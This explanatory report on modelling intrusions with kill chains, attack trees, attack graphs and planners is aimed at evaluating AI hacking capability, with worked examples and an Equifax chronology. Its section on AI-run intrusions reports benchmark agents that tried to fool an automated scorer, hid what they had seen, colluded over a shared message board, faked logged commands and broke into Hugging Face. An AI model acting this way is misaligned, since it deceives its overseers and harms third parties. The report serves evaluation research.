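# Attack trees, attack graphs and planning models for assessing AI intrusion capability

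## What are attack trees, attack graphs and planning models?

Attack trees, attack graphs and planning models are formal descriptions of the ways an attacker could reach a goal in a computer system. An attack tree breaks the goal down into smaller goals. An attack graph shows which further actions become possible after each gain the attacker makes. A planning model lists the actions available to the attacker, and a program searches them for a sequence that reaches the goal. Security analysts use these models to find weak points in networks, and evaluators of artificial intelligence use them to build and score tests of how well an AI system can attack a network. Unlike the more familiar description of an attack as a series of stages, these models include alternative routes, so an attacker who fails at one step may have another way to reach the same result.

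### Intrusions and their stages

In an intrusion, someone gets into a network without permission and uses that access, often to steal data. The machine an attacker can reach from the internet seldom holds the data, so the attacker takes control of it and uses it as a foothold, a base for further actions. From there the attacker looks for passwords and weaknesses and uses them to move to other machines, a process security specialists call lateral movement. In this field, a privilege is anything the attacker has gained that makes a further action possible, such as control of a machine or a valid password.

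Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted American military targeting doctrine into the best-known stage model, the cyber kill chain. It has seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks and researches a target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target.
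4. Exploitation: the code runs.
5. Installation: the code sets up a back door.
6. Command and control: the back door opens a channel to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do.

The attacker has to complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. The word "chain" refers to this dependence. This was good news for defenders, who had tended to assume that the attacker had the advantage.

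In this model, a single chain contains no choices, so an attacker's adaptation shows up only when an analyst compares one chain with another. The paper's own case study illustrates this. In March 2009 the defence company Lockheed Martin, where the three worked, faced three attempts by the same adversary. The third used a different kind of file and a previously unknown flaw, but it shared its back door with the earlier attempts, and the defenders caught it through what it had in common with them. Hutchins and colleagues chart these attempts as three separate chains, side by side. The model also gives little room to lateral movement, which falls inside the seventh phase along with everything else that happens after the attacker has a working foothold.

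MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, of what attackers do in real incidents. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's aims (such as "Credential Access"), and techniques, which are methods of achieving them. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no order and need not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's aims change along the way. People often read them as a sequence because ATT&CK diagrams set them out from left to right. MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in its *Updates* (2026) for April, so older papers list 14 tactics instead of the current 15. The current version, number 20, came with MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October and added techniques in which attackers use AI or target it.

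### Why evaluators of AI work stage by stage

The AI systems being assessed are mostly agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Evaluators want to know whether such an agent could carry out an intrusion, but networks vary too much to test it against all of them. Dividing an intrusion into stages lets evaluators use the same stages to assess agents on different networks.

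*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for testing AI on the separate stages of an attack. It argues that some stages have always taken a lot of time or expertise, which has kept most people from attempting sophisticated attacks. If AI makes such a stage quick or easy, that barrier disappears. The team at Google DeepMind therefore derived seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, looked in each for bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up most, and focused its tests on them. Working through whole chains also showed that evaluators had paid much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities but little to reconnaissance, evasion and maintaining access to a system. Unlike a bare score on a hacking puzzle, a result tied to a stage gives defenders some idea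 of where to spend money.

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly advises companies to set out clear kill chains and find the steps where an AI model's help would matter most to an attacker.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered and rejected attack trees in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They wanted to estimate the economic harm from whole classes of attack, such as ransomware against small firms, but a tree describes one particular network, which cannot represent a whole class. Data at that level of detail are also sparse, and experts would have to estimate an impractical number of probabilities, including how each depends on the others. So they used ATT&CK tactics as steps and asked experts for one probability of success per tactic.

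Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may use a tactic several times, skip it, or take the tactics in a different order, but in their model the attacker has to succeed at every tactic that a scenario includes. The model allows alternatives only within a tactic, where they are grouped as an "OR" or a "CHOICE". Either way, one successful technique is enough, but the attacker can try every technique in an "OR" and only one in a "CHOICE". This makes a large difference to the attacker's odds of success.

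Other evaluators go further and test sub-capabilities, which are single skills such as finding credentials or writing an exploit. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, lists such skills in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*. The list expressly leaves out planning and orchestration, on the grounds that they are not specific to cybersecurity. That is a reasonable way to sort skills, and Irregular does monitor planning in its evaluations. But the company also observes that weakness in planning and orchestration commonly limits AI systems, so the list omits abilities that often decide the outcome.

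A test of a whole intrusion can still be scored in stages. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a cyber range (a closed practice network) in which an agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the score depends on how many milestones the agent reaches. An agent that fails near the end therefore gets credit for its progress, which is an advantage over a pass-or-fail result. However, the score does not show whether the agent got that far with its first idea or after abandoning several others.

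This matters because developers' safety frameworks converge on two dangers, one of which is an AI system that carries out an entire attack without help. Frontier Model Forum describes such a system as capable of "planning, executing, and adapting attacks without guidance". Stage-by-stage tests mainly measure execution, and measure planning and adapting less.

### Three ways to describe a choice of routes

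Attack trees are the oldest of the three models in security. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces them to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. Threat logic trees resemble fault trees, which safety engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. The name "attack tree" first appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though people usually credit Schneier, whose article *Attack Trees* (1999) made the idea popular.

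Schneier's example is a safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, stands at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to get there: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place so that it opens easily later. Any one will do, so this is an OR. Further down, one way to learn the combination is to overhear it, and for that the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. Both are necessary, so this is an AND. The analyst keeps dividing goals until the bottom of the tree holds actions simple enough to judge one by one, and can then work back up to a verdict on the goal. (Researchers later gave these diagrams an exact mathematical meaning.)

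Researchers developed attack graphs to address shortcomings in this family of methods. Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, objected that fault trees cannot represent repeated attempts, or an attacker who starts at one machine, hops to two others, then returns to the first and sets out in a new direction with greater privileges. Working at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, they proposed a graph in which each node is a state of the attack, meaning which machines the attacker has reached, with what level of access, and what the attacker has changed so far. Each edge, or link, is a single action that turns one state into another. In many later versions, the nodes stand for single privileges and actions instead of whole states, which keeps the graph smaller. In both kinds, software generates the graph from a description of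 the network and a library of known attack steps, so nobody has to work out each route by hand.

Swiler and Phillips also criticized the security scanners of their day, which listed the weaknesses on each machine in a network but did not show how an attacker could link them together. A list of an AI model's separate skills has much the same limitation.

Trees are still popular because a structure without loops is easier to draw and much faster to analyse. Kordy and colleagues counted more than 30 loop-free methods by 2012. General graphs can represent more, but the number of possible states can become unmanageably large.

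Planning models come instead from research on robots and problem-solving programs from around 1970. The modeller describes each action by its preconditions (what must hold before the attacker can take it) and its effects (what holds afterwards), and adds a starting situation and a goal. If every action works reliably, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If actions can fail, it searches for a policy, a rule that gives the next action for each situation the attacker might be in. Swiler and Phillips already came close to planning when they ran shortest-path algorithms over their graph to find the attacks with the lowest cost or the best chance of success.

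These models overlap, and the same facts about a network can often go into all of them, but they have different uses. An analyst uses an attack tree to break down a goal and an attack graph to see which privileges enable which actions, while a planner uses a planning model to choose what to do next.

### An example network

A small fictional network illustrates the differences. The attacker wants the contents of a database, *d*. To log in to *d*, the attacker needs both control of a file server, *f*, and a credential, *c*, such as an administrator's password. From outside, the attacker can reach only a web server, *w*, and a staff member's computer, *s*. The attacker can try each action once, and the outcome of one attempt does not affect the outcome of another.

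| Action | What it needs | What it gives | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the web server | nothing | *w* | 0.6 |
| Break into the staff computer | nothing | *s* | 0.5 |
| Attack the file server from *w* | *w* | *f* | 0.5 |
| Look for the credential from *w* | *w* | *c* | 0.2 |
| Attack the file server from *s* | *s* | *f* | 0.5 |
| Look for the credential from *s* | *s* | *c* | 0.8 |
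| Log in to the database | *f* and *c* | *d* | 1 |

Suppose an attacker breaks into the staff computer, finds the credential there, takes over the file server and logs in. As a list of phases, the attack reads:

1. Initial access (*s*)
2. Credential access (*c*)
3. Lateral movement (*f*)
4. Collection of the data (*d*)

The list is accurate. The chance of completing it from start to finish is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.20. An evaluator could write a separate test for each line to find out where an agent gets stuck.

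The table can also be drawn as a graph. Two arrows leave the outside world, one to *w* and one to *s*. Each of those machines has one arrow to *f* and another to *c*, and the arrows from *f* and *c* both lead to the login. The graph shows several things that the list does not.

It has lost an entry point. The web server is the easier machine to break into, but an attacker who relies on it alone has only a 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06 chance of success, because the credential is hard to find from there. The chance of success at "credential access" in this network is 0.2 or 0.8 depending on an earlier decision, so an evaluator who gives that phase a single number is assuming a particular route.

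The list also puts credential access before lateral movement, which wrongly implies that the attacker needs *c* to get *f*. The two are independent requirements, and the attacker can meet them in either order and from different machines, for instance by taking the file server from *w* and finding the credential on *s*.

Most importantly for tests of AI, the list has no way back from failure. Say the attacker holds *s* and *c*, but the attack on the file server from *s* fails. In the list, the attempt is over at phase three. In the graph, the attacker can go back outside, break into the web server and attack the file server from there, with a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of still reaching the database. An agent that notices this and an agent that gives up have the same record up to the moment of failure. (Real intruders do double back in this way, at least some of the time.)

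An attack tree of the same network has the login at the top, an AND below it that joins *f* and *c*, and under each of those an OR between "from *w*" and "from *s*". The tree includes all the alternatives, but "break into the web server" appears under both *f* and *c*, although the attacker has to do it only once. Anyone who calculates with the tree has to account for this. A planner would work directly from the table. If attempts take no time and carry no risk of detection, there is little to plan, since the attacker may as well try everything. Otherwise, it matters which attempts come first and when the attacker stops.

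Choosing a route through a network, and knowing when to abandon it, may be a separate ability from carrying out each step well. If so, an agent could do well on every stage-by-stage test and still fail in a real network, or it could do better there than its scores suggest because it recovers well from failure. Do stage-by-stage tests miss this ability, and do graph-based tests with several routes and real dead ends capture it?

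## Do real intrusions branch and loop?

Records of real intrusions can test the complaint that phase models are too linear. An intruder loops by returning to an earlier phase, and branches by choosing among several available routes. Loops are easier to find in the records, but they are weaker evidence that an intruder can change path, because an intruder can return to an earlier phase just to repeat the same actions.

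### The Equifax breach

In 2017 intruders stole the personal records of at least 145.5 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company. Two official documents describe the theft in detail. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, relies on Equifax's files and staff. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020) is an indictment of four members of the Chinese military. It contains allegations rather than court findings, but it dates individual actions.

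In GAO's account, the intruders broke into Equifax's website for disputing credit file errors through a publicly known flaw that the company had failed to patch. From there they searched other databases and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the 3 databases connected with the site to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the data in small pieces. Equifax noticed the attack after about 76 days.

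Told this way, the breach is a tidy sequence of entry, credentials, lateral movement and theft. The dated actions are less tidy:

| Date in 2017 | What the intruders did | Return to an earlier kill chain phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Scanned Equifax and found the flaw; later got in and ran test commands, but took nothing | None |
| 13 May | Broke in, installed a back door, obtained credentials and sampled records | Only if these were the same people as in March |
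| 16 June | Uploaded another back door | Installation |
| 5–7 July | Logged in to three databases in turn, with a different stolen account each time, and searched them | None, but the same actions repeat |
| 7 July | Exploited the flaw in the website again | Exploitation |
| 7 and 9 July | Scouted the website again | Reconnaissance |
| 10 July | Uploaded another back door, then packaged and downloaded more data | Installation |
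| Until 30 July | Went on querying, compressing, downloading and deleting | None, but the same actions repeat |

The intruders reached the last phase of the kill chain on 13 May, when they sampled records, and then returned to earlier phases at least four times. GAO treats the March entry as a separate incident by unidentified people, so it may not belong to the same operation.

This is good evidence of looping, but it shows little about changing route. On 7 July the intruders exploited the same flaw in the same website as in May. The indictment gives no reason for any of the returns. The intruders may have lost access or wanted spare back doors, or several people may have been working from different machines without much coordination. Only in the first case would they have been recovering from a failure.

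The move to 48 more databases also involved little choice. In the fictional network, reaching the only database ends the attack. At Equifax, each database gave the intruders more data, so they had reason to repeat a working routine for as long as nobody stopped them. An attack tree does not describe this very well, because neither OR nor AND fits a goal where each further success adds to the gain.

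To turn the Equifax breach into a test, evaluators have had to decide what happened. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its practice networks on a version in which the attackers take over two web servers and find the credentials on one of them. GAO mentions a single server and places the credentials in a data store that the intruders discovered by searching from it. An attacker can therefore waste time on the wrong server in *Incalmo*'s version, whereas GAO describes a search with only one way in.

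### Order across many incidents

One breach cannot show how common loops are. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue links each recorded use of a technique to the report that documents it, so researchers can check those reports for the order of events. *Mining Temporal Attack Patterns from Cyberthreat Intelligence Reports* (2024) uses such reports to identify how two actions in an attack relate in time. It then looks for pairs of techniques that frequently recur with the same relation, and calls these temporal attack patterns.

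Such patterns are some evidence for phases. If one technique regularly precedes another across many incidents, the order is more than a convenience of the diagram. But each pattern describes only two techniques, not a whole intrusion. Suppose an intruder steals a credential, moves to a second machine, and steals another credential there. A study of pairs may record that credential theft precedes movement, and perhaps also that movement precedes credential theft, but neither pair shows that a single intruder returned to an earlier technique. To find the share of intrusions in which this happens, researchers would need to compare complete sequences.

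MITRE's Attack Flow project comes closer to that. It provides a format for drawing an incident as a graph of ATT&CK techniques, with AND and OR operators where routes meet, and a public corpus of a few dozen such graphs. The format can record branches that a list of phases could not show. However, the corpus is a collection of worked examples, most of which analysts draw from published reports. A count of its loops would therefore depend on which incidents people chose to draw, and how fully others had described them, as much as on how intruders behave in general.

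### Intrusions run by AI

*Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that divides fairly well into phases. Attackers who Anthropic believed were sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation or to decide what data to take.

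Those decisions came at the boundaries between phases, so in this case the phases reflect how the attackers divided the work. Between decisions, the AI could try things and fail. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work, and people had to check its results. Anthropic published a summary but not the logs, so outsiders cannot count the failed attempts or see what the AI did after each one.

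Much more is known about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did from their messages, actions and written reasoning.

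Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They held back because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. An agent that had already seen its flag needed two things: a way to make the answer look legitimate, and a way to hide that it had seen the flag earlier. One agent took on the role of coordinator and assigned others to three approaches:

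- Replacing the target program with an easier one would have met the first need but not the second.
- Tampering with transcripts would have met both, but only if agents could alter past records.
- Tampering with the scoring process would have met both.

The problem has the structure of an attack tree, though nobody drew one. Both needs must be met (an AND), and each can be met in any one of several ways (an OR).

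The attack on Hugging Face began as a side branch of this work. Agents hoped that data stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working credentials exposed on the internet. Others tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and some were rejected because they looked like bots. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents left their other work to join in, and the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. That afternoon one agent ran its own code on a server, and the group spread to other machines.

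Some lines of work failed. The coordinator thought Hugging Face's systems might also host the benchmark's target programs, which would have let agents swap in easier ones. It sent agents to look and told them to report negative results too. They found no connection, and the coordinator seems to have dropped the idea, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. In fact, OpenAI was not checking transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags on the first evening.

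This intrusion branched far more than anything in the Equifax documents. From Hugging Face's side alone, though, it would look like an orderly sequence of stolen credentials, access to files, control of a server and lateral movement. Only the agents' own records show the competing projects and the mistaken belief behind them.

The episode doesn't prove that a single AI agent is good at changing path, because hundreds of agents were at work and many routes were already under way when one failed. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. A lone agent has no others to rely on, so it has to notice for itself that a route has failed and go back. Some individual agents did switch. One read about the Hugging Face discovery on the board, compared it with its current project, and moved over. But another agent had already found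 that better option, and switching to it is easier than working out where to turn after a failure.

### What the records leave out

Investigators of an ordinary intrusion work from whatever traces remain. Equifax reconstructed the sequence from logs that the intruders had not damaged or erased. According to the Department of Justice, the intruders deleted data archives after downloading them and set at least one of their own rented servers to wipe its logs every day. Equifax's systems had recorded the intruders' commands, so investigators could still identify some unsuccessful steps. GAO reports that only a portion of the 9,000 queries returned personal data, but the others were not all failures, because the intruders also used queries to learn how the databases were laid out. A plan that the intruders discussed and dropped would have left no trace on Equifax's machines.

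Published reports therefore emphasise the route that worked. They also tend to be written for defenders, who want to know which weaknesses to fix more than which mistakes the attacker made. So a report of a straight path is weak evidence that the intruder followed one, but a reported loop probably happened.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because official investigations cover large, long-running breaches, which give intruders more time to come back. The Equifax intruders had 76 days. A quick theft from a small firm, which would not get a government report, might involve no returns at all.

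Agents' logs solve part of this problem, since they record failed attempts and often the reasoning behind a change of plan. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number seem to break off early. In about 7 per cent, the agent had somewhere made the record show one command while another ran, although METR found only small tests of this trick. There was so much material that METR relied on AI agents to read most of it, and it caught them making errors. The dataset also covers only agents that used the message board, so an agent that hit a dead end alone and gave up would not be in it.

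### What phases are good for

Defenders of phase models can accept most of this. They reply that phases are categories for sorting actions and were never meant as a timetable. MITRE takes this view of its own tactics.

Kabanov and Madnick (2020) use phases in this way in *A Systematic Study of the Control Failures in the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, which explains why the company's defences failed. They reject the idea that a complex incident is one initial failure that cascades through a system, but they still use the kill chain to organize their findings. They put the unpatched flaw under exploitation and the failure to spot suspicious traffic under command and control. The intruders exploited the flaw at least twice, but that doesn't matter for explaining why the defences failed, because a patch would have prevented every attempt.

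The categories fit awkwardly in places. Kabanov and Madnick file the attack's spread beyond its entry point under installation, because the kill chain has no phase for lateral movement. A list with a slot for every phase can also lead analysts to put something in each. Kabanov and Madnick include a weakness under reconnaissance, although they can only hypothesize about how the attackers found the vulnerable website.

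Paul Pols's phase model in *The Unified Kill Chain* (2017) deals with several of these objections. He combined the kill chain with ATT&CK and extended the result to 18 phases, with separate ones for lateral movement and for using one machine to reach another. Attackers can skip phases, repeat them or take them out of order, so the model can represent the Equifax intruders' returns.

But if almost any phase can follow any other, the model no longer shows what an attacker can do next in a particular network. In the fictional network, even a model with 18 phases uses the same label, "credential access", for the easy search from the staff computer and the hard one from the web server. Even if the model allows a phase to repeat, an analyst can't use it to work out which machine to repeat the phase from. This part of the criticism still holds, and it concerns missing preconditions and options more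 than the order of the phases.

The two approaches are also compatible. Singer and colleagues describe expert human testers as working in a loop, in which they choose a task, attempt it, update what they know and control, and choose again. The tasks are kill chain steps such as reconnaissance and exploitation, and the attacker's current knowledge and privileges determine which step makes sense next.

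Even if intrusions loop, AI tests can still measure skills separately and label the results by phase. Loops are a problem for a score or risk estimate that assumes an attacker passes through each phase once, with one fixed chance of success. It is hard to say how large a problem, because the Equifax intruders repeated themselves often without clearly needing a new route, and the best-documented case of changing routes involved hundreds of agents helping one another.

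## What can be calculated from an attack tree?

An attack tree can show the lowest cost of reaching a goal, the least skill an attacker needs, or whether the goal is possible. The analyst gives each basic action at the bottom of the tree a value, then combines these values up to the goal. Schneier described this method informally in 1999, and later researchers worked out when it gives the right answer. The result can be wrong when one action helps with two subgoals, which is common in networks because an attacker can do many things from a single foothold.

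### The attacks a tree stands for

Analysts can draw the same attacks as quite different trees, depending on how they group the steps. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, therefore set the grouping aside and defined a tree's meaning as the collection of attacks it contains. Each attack is a bundle of basic actions that together reach the goal. The actions in a bundle have no order, but the same action can occur more than once. Three rules produce the bundles:

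- A basic action gives one bundle, which contains only that action.
- An OR gives all the bundles of all its branches.
- An AND gives every bundle that results from taking one bundle from each branch and merging them.

In the fictional network, the attacker can get the file server *f* from either the web server *w* or the staff computer *s*, and likewise the credential *c*, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 bundles:

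| Source of *f* | Source of *c* | Bundle |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | *w* | Break into *w* (twice), attack *f* from *w*, look for *c* from *w*, log in |
| *s* | *s* | Break into *s* (twice), attack *f* from *s*, look for *c* from *s*, log in |
| *w* | *s* | Break into *w*, attack *f* from *w*, break into *s*, look for *c* from *s*, log in |
| *s* | *w* | Break into *s*, attack *f* from *s*, break into *w*, look for *c* from *w*, log in |

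The first two bundles contain a break-in twice because it appears in the tree under both *f* and *c*.

Mauw and Oostdijk proved that two trees have the same bundles exactly when an analyst can turn one into the other by merging nested ANDs and writing out alternatives separately. The subgoals in the middle of a tree therefore help people read it but don't change which attacks the tree describes.

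### Working upwards

The number of bundles can multiply at every AND, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. The bottom-up method avoids the list by visiting each node once and applying a fixed rule there:

| Quantity | At an OR | At an AND |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Possible if any branch is possible | Possible only if every branch is possible |
| Minimum cost | Cost of the cheapest branch | Sum of the branches |
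| Minimum skill | Lowest level among the branches | Highest level among the branches |

The first two rules come from Schneier, and the third comes from Mauw and Oostdijk. An AND takes the highest skill level because an attacker who can do the hardest action can also do the easier ones. Suppose breaking into the staff computer needs skill level 3 and finding the credential there needs level 1, while the same steps through the web server need levels 2 and 5. The two branches then require levels 3 and 5, so an attacker needs at least level 3 to get the credential.

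An analyst can also change a value in the tree and see how the value at the root changes. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead.

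The method is valid if two conditions hold. The first is that the arithmetic obeys a distributive law. For costs, the law is *a* + min(*b*, *c*) = min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*), which means the total is the same whether the attacker chooses the cheaper of *b* and *c* before or after adding *a*.

Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defending against every attack as a plausible quantity that breaks this law. To stop one attack, the defender blocks whichever of its actions is cheapest to block, so an AND takes the minimum cost. To stop all the alternatives, the defender must block each one, so an OR adds the costs. Suppose the attacker needs *a* and either *b* or *c*, and that blocking costs 1 for *a* and 5 for each of the others. Working up the tree gives min(1, 5 + 5) = 1. But the result depends on how the tree is drawn. If the analyst writes the same attacks as two separate bundles, {*a*, *b*}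 and {*a*, *c*}, the answer is 1 + 1 = 2, because the cost of blocking *a* is counted twice.

The other condition is that the tree's branches share no actions. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that, when this holds, the method works for any quantity that obeys the law. The fictional network's tree doesn't meet this condition, because some of its branches share actions.

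### Paying for one foothold twice

Suppose every action in the network costs 1. Getting *f* costs 2 from either machine, 1 for the break-in and 1 for the attack on the file server. Getting *c* also costs 2. With the login, the bottom-up method gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which counts the break-in twice. An attacker who breaks into *s* once can attack *f* and look for *c* from there, then log in, for a total of 4.

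The error can also lead an analyst to the wrong route. Suppose each break-in costs 3, the attack on *f* costs 1 from *w* and 2 from *s*, the search for *c* costs 2 from *w* and 1 from *s*, and the login costs 1. The method compares the costs for *f* and *c* separately. Since *f* is cheaper from *w* and *c* is cheaper from *s*, it selects a route that uses both machines and costs 9. Using either machine alone costs 7.

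Whether it is a mistake to count the shared action twice depends on what the repetition means. Mauw and Oostdijk let a shared action stand for something the attacker does more than once, so 5 is correct on their reading. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with a reading based on ordinary logic, in which repetition makes no difference. The logical reading suits a foothold that lasts. If the attacker loses the foothold and has to regain it, as the Equifax intruders may have done, the second break-in should be counted too.

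Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues count a shared action once. They draw it as a single node with a link from each subgoal it serves. The diagram is then no longer strictly a tree, but a directed acyclic graph, meaning a network of one-way links without loops. (Researchers still call it an attack tree.)

Exact calculation on these graphs is hard because knowing the lowest cost of each subgoal is no longer enough. The analyst also has to know which actions that cost covers, and keep higher-cost options in case they share more actions with the rest of the attack. Having 20 subgoals with two options each gives over a million combinations. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding a successful attack with the fewest actions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

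Their own method uses a binary decision diagram, which branches on whether each action is done, one action at a time, and merges branches that leave the same problem to solve for the remaining actions. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of actions, but is often compact in practice. If part of the graph connects to the rest only through its top node, an analyst can also solve that part separately and replace it with a single value.

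The difficulty is mostly theoretical for hand-drawn trees. *Attack Tree Distance*, a draft by Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), reports that the largest tree in an earlier study had around 50 nodes. *Attack Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) reports that decision diagrams performed well on randomly generated examples of several hundred nodes. Trees that software generates from a large network could be much bigger.

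Counting a shared action twice does not change some quantities. If the attacker needs skill level 3 to break into the staff computer, counting that requirement twice still gives 3. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method stays correct with shared actions when repetition makes no difference and an unnecessary action can never improve the result. Minimum skill and the possibility of an attack meet both conditions, but cost and the chance of success do not.

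### Adding order and a defender

An ordinary AND doesn't specify the order of its branches. Researchers had long added ordered versions informally, and Jhawar and colleagues defined the idea precisely as a sequential AND, or SAND, which succeeds only if the attacker reaches its subgoals in a fixed order. With SAND, each attack is a small graph in which some actions follow one another and others can happen in parallel.

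An analyst of the fictional network can use a SAND to require that the break-in come before any action from that machine and that the login come last. An ordinary AND allows *f* and *c* to happen in either order.

When the order of steps is known, an analyst can also calculate how long an attack takes. If each action takes an hour and several people can work at once, they can get both *f* and *c* in the first two hours and log in during the third. A single attacker doing one action at a time needs at least four hours. The network has both ordered steps and shared actions, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left open the problem of how to calculate efficiently for that combination. With only seven actions, an analyst can still check every possibility.

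A plain attack tree also covers only the attacker's actions, as *How hard can it be?* (2024) notes. Kordy and others introduced attack-defence trees to include the defender's actions as well. In these trees, an attack node can have a countermeasure attached, which the analyst breaks down in the same way as an attack. The tree can also include the attacker's response to the countermeasure (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025, *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*).

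When the model includes both an attacker and a defender, the useful result is often the attacker's minimum cost for each amount the defender spends. Suppose the defender of the fictional network can remove the credential from the staff computer at a cost of 1 or take the web server offline at a cost of 3. If every attack action costs 1, neither measure alone raises the attacker's minimum cost above 4, because the attacker still has a complete route through the other machine. Both measures together cost the defender 4 and make the attacker's goal impossible.

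The result also depends on who makes each choice. The cost of an ordinary OR node is that of its cheapest branch, because the attacker is free to pick it. In *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative*, Horne, Mauw and Tiu distinguish these choices from ones that the environment or an active defender makes. If the defender decides which of two machines to leave exposed, the attacker may have to take the more expensive route.

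### What a tree cannot express

Even with these additions, a tree describes which combinations of actions succeed but leaves out most of what happens during an attack. It doesn't record the attacker's current state, so an analyst has to update the values by hand after every action. Suppose the attacker holds *s* and *c*, but the attack on *f* from *s* has failed. The analyst sets the cost of the completed actions to zero, marks the failed one as impossible and recalculates. The remaining cost is 3, for breaking into *w*, attacking *f* from there and logging in.

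A tree cannot contain a loop either. Mauw and Oostdijk leave loops for later work, along with preconditions and effects. An analyst can represent a second attempt as another branch, but has to decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

Standard attack trees also can't represent loss of access, because adding an action to a successful attack never makes it fail. In a real intrusion, an extra search can set off an alarm and cause the attacker to lose the foothold. An attack-defence tree can include the alarm as a countermeasure, but it doesn't track what the attacker held before the alarm or still holds afterwards.

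The most serious omission for testing AI agents is what the attacker learns during the attack. The analyst sets the values before the attack starts, and the calculation finds the best attack for someone who already knows the whole tree. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts who take the most promising branch of an OR presume that the attacker will too, and that they usually leave this kind of assumption unstated. A real agent has to find the branches first, and a failed attempt may change its view of which to try next. The calculated minimum cost is therefore a lower limit, because an agent's actual cost will include its unsuccessful attempts.

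An agent can also be wrong about what it needs. A tree based on the beliefs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had an unnecessary branch under an AND node, because nobody was checking how they had obtained their answers.

### How much depends on who draws it

All these results depend on the quality of the tree. Schneier advises thinking of every attack you can, then giving the tree to someone else to add what you missed, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, found that building a tree often relies on personal experience, which causes "significant variance between attack trees". Oliveira and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of guidance about how to break down a goal, and add that people don't agree on what a node is. In one published tree, some nodes describe events, such as incorrect monitoring, while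 others are objects, such as "Database".

Schiele and Gadyatskaya's acceptability study gives some idea of how far people agree under easy conditions. They turned an existing attack-defence tree into a written description and asked students to draw a tree from it, without telling them an original existed. Of 89 drawings, 57 (64 per cent) matched the original on all seven counts compared, such as the numbers of attack nodes, ANDs and levels. Most of the others differed on only a few. Computer science students and students from fields such as law did about equally well.

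*Attack Tree Distance* also compares the labels on the nodes. In its main test of agreement, 39 students each drew a tree from a written scenario and were told to include everything in the scenario and nothing else. The trees were nearly identical on three of the paper's four measures, once labels with similar meanings counted as matches. Differences were larger on the fourth, possibly because it counts a change in the order of branches as a difference.

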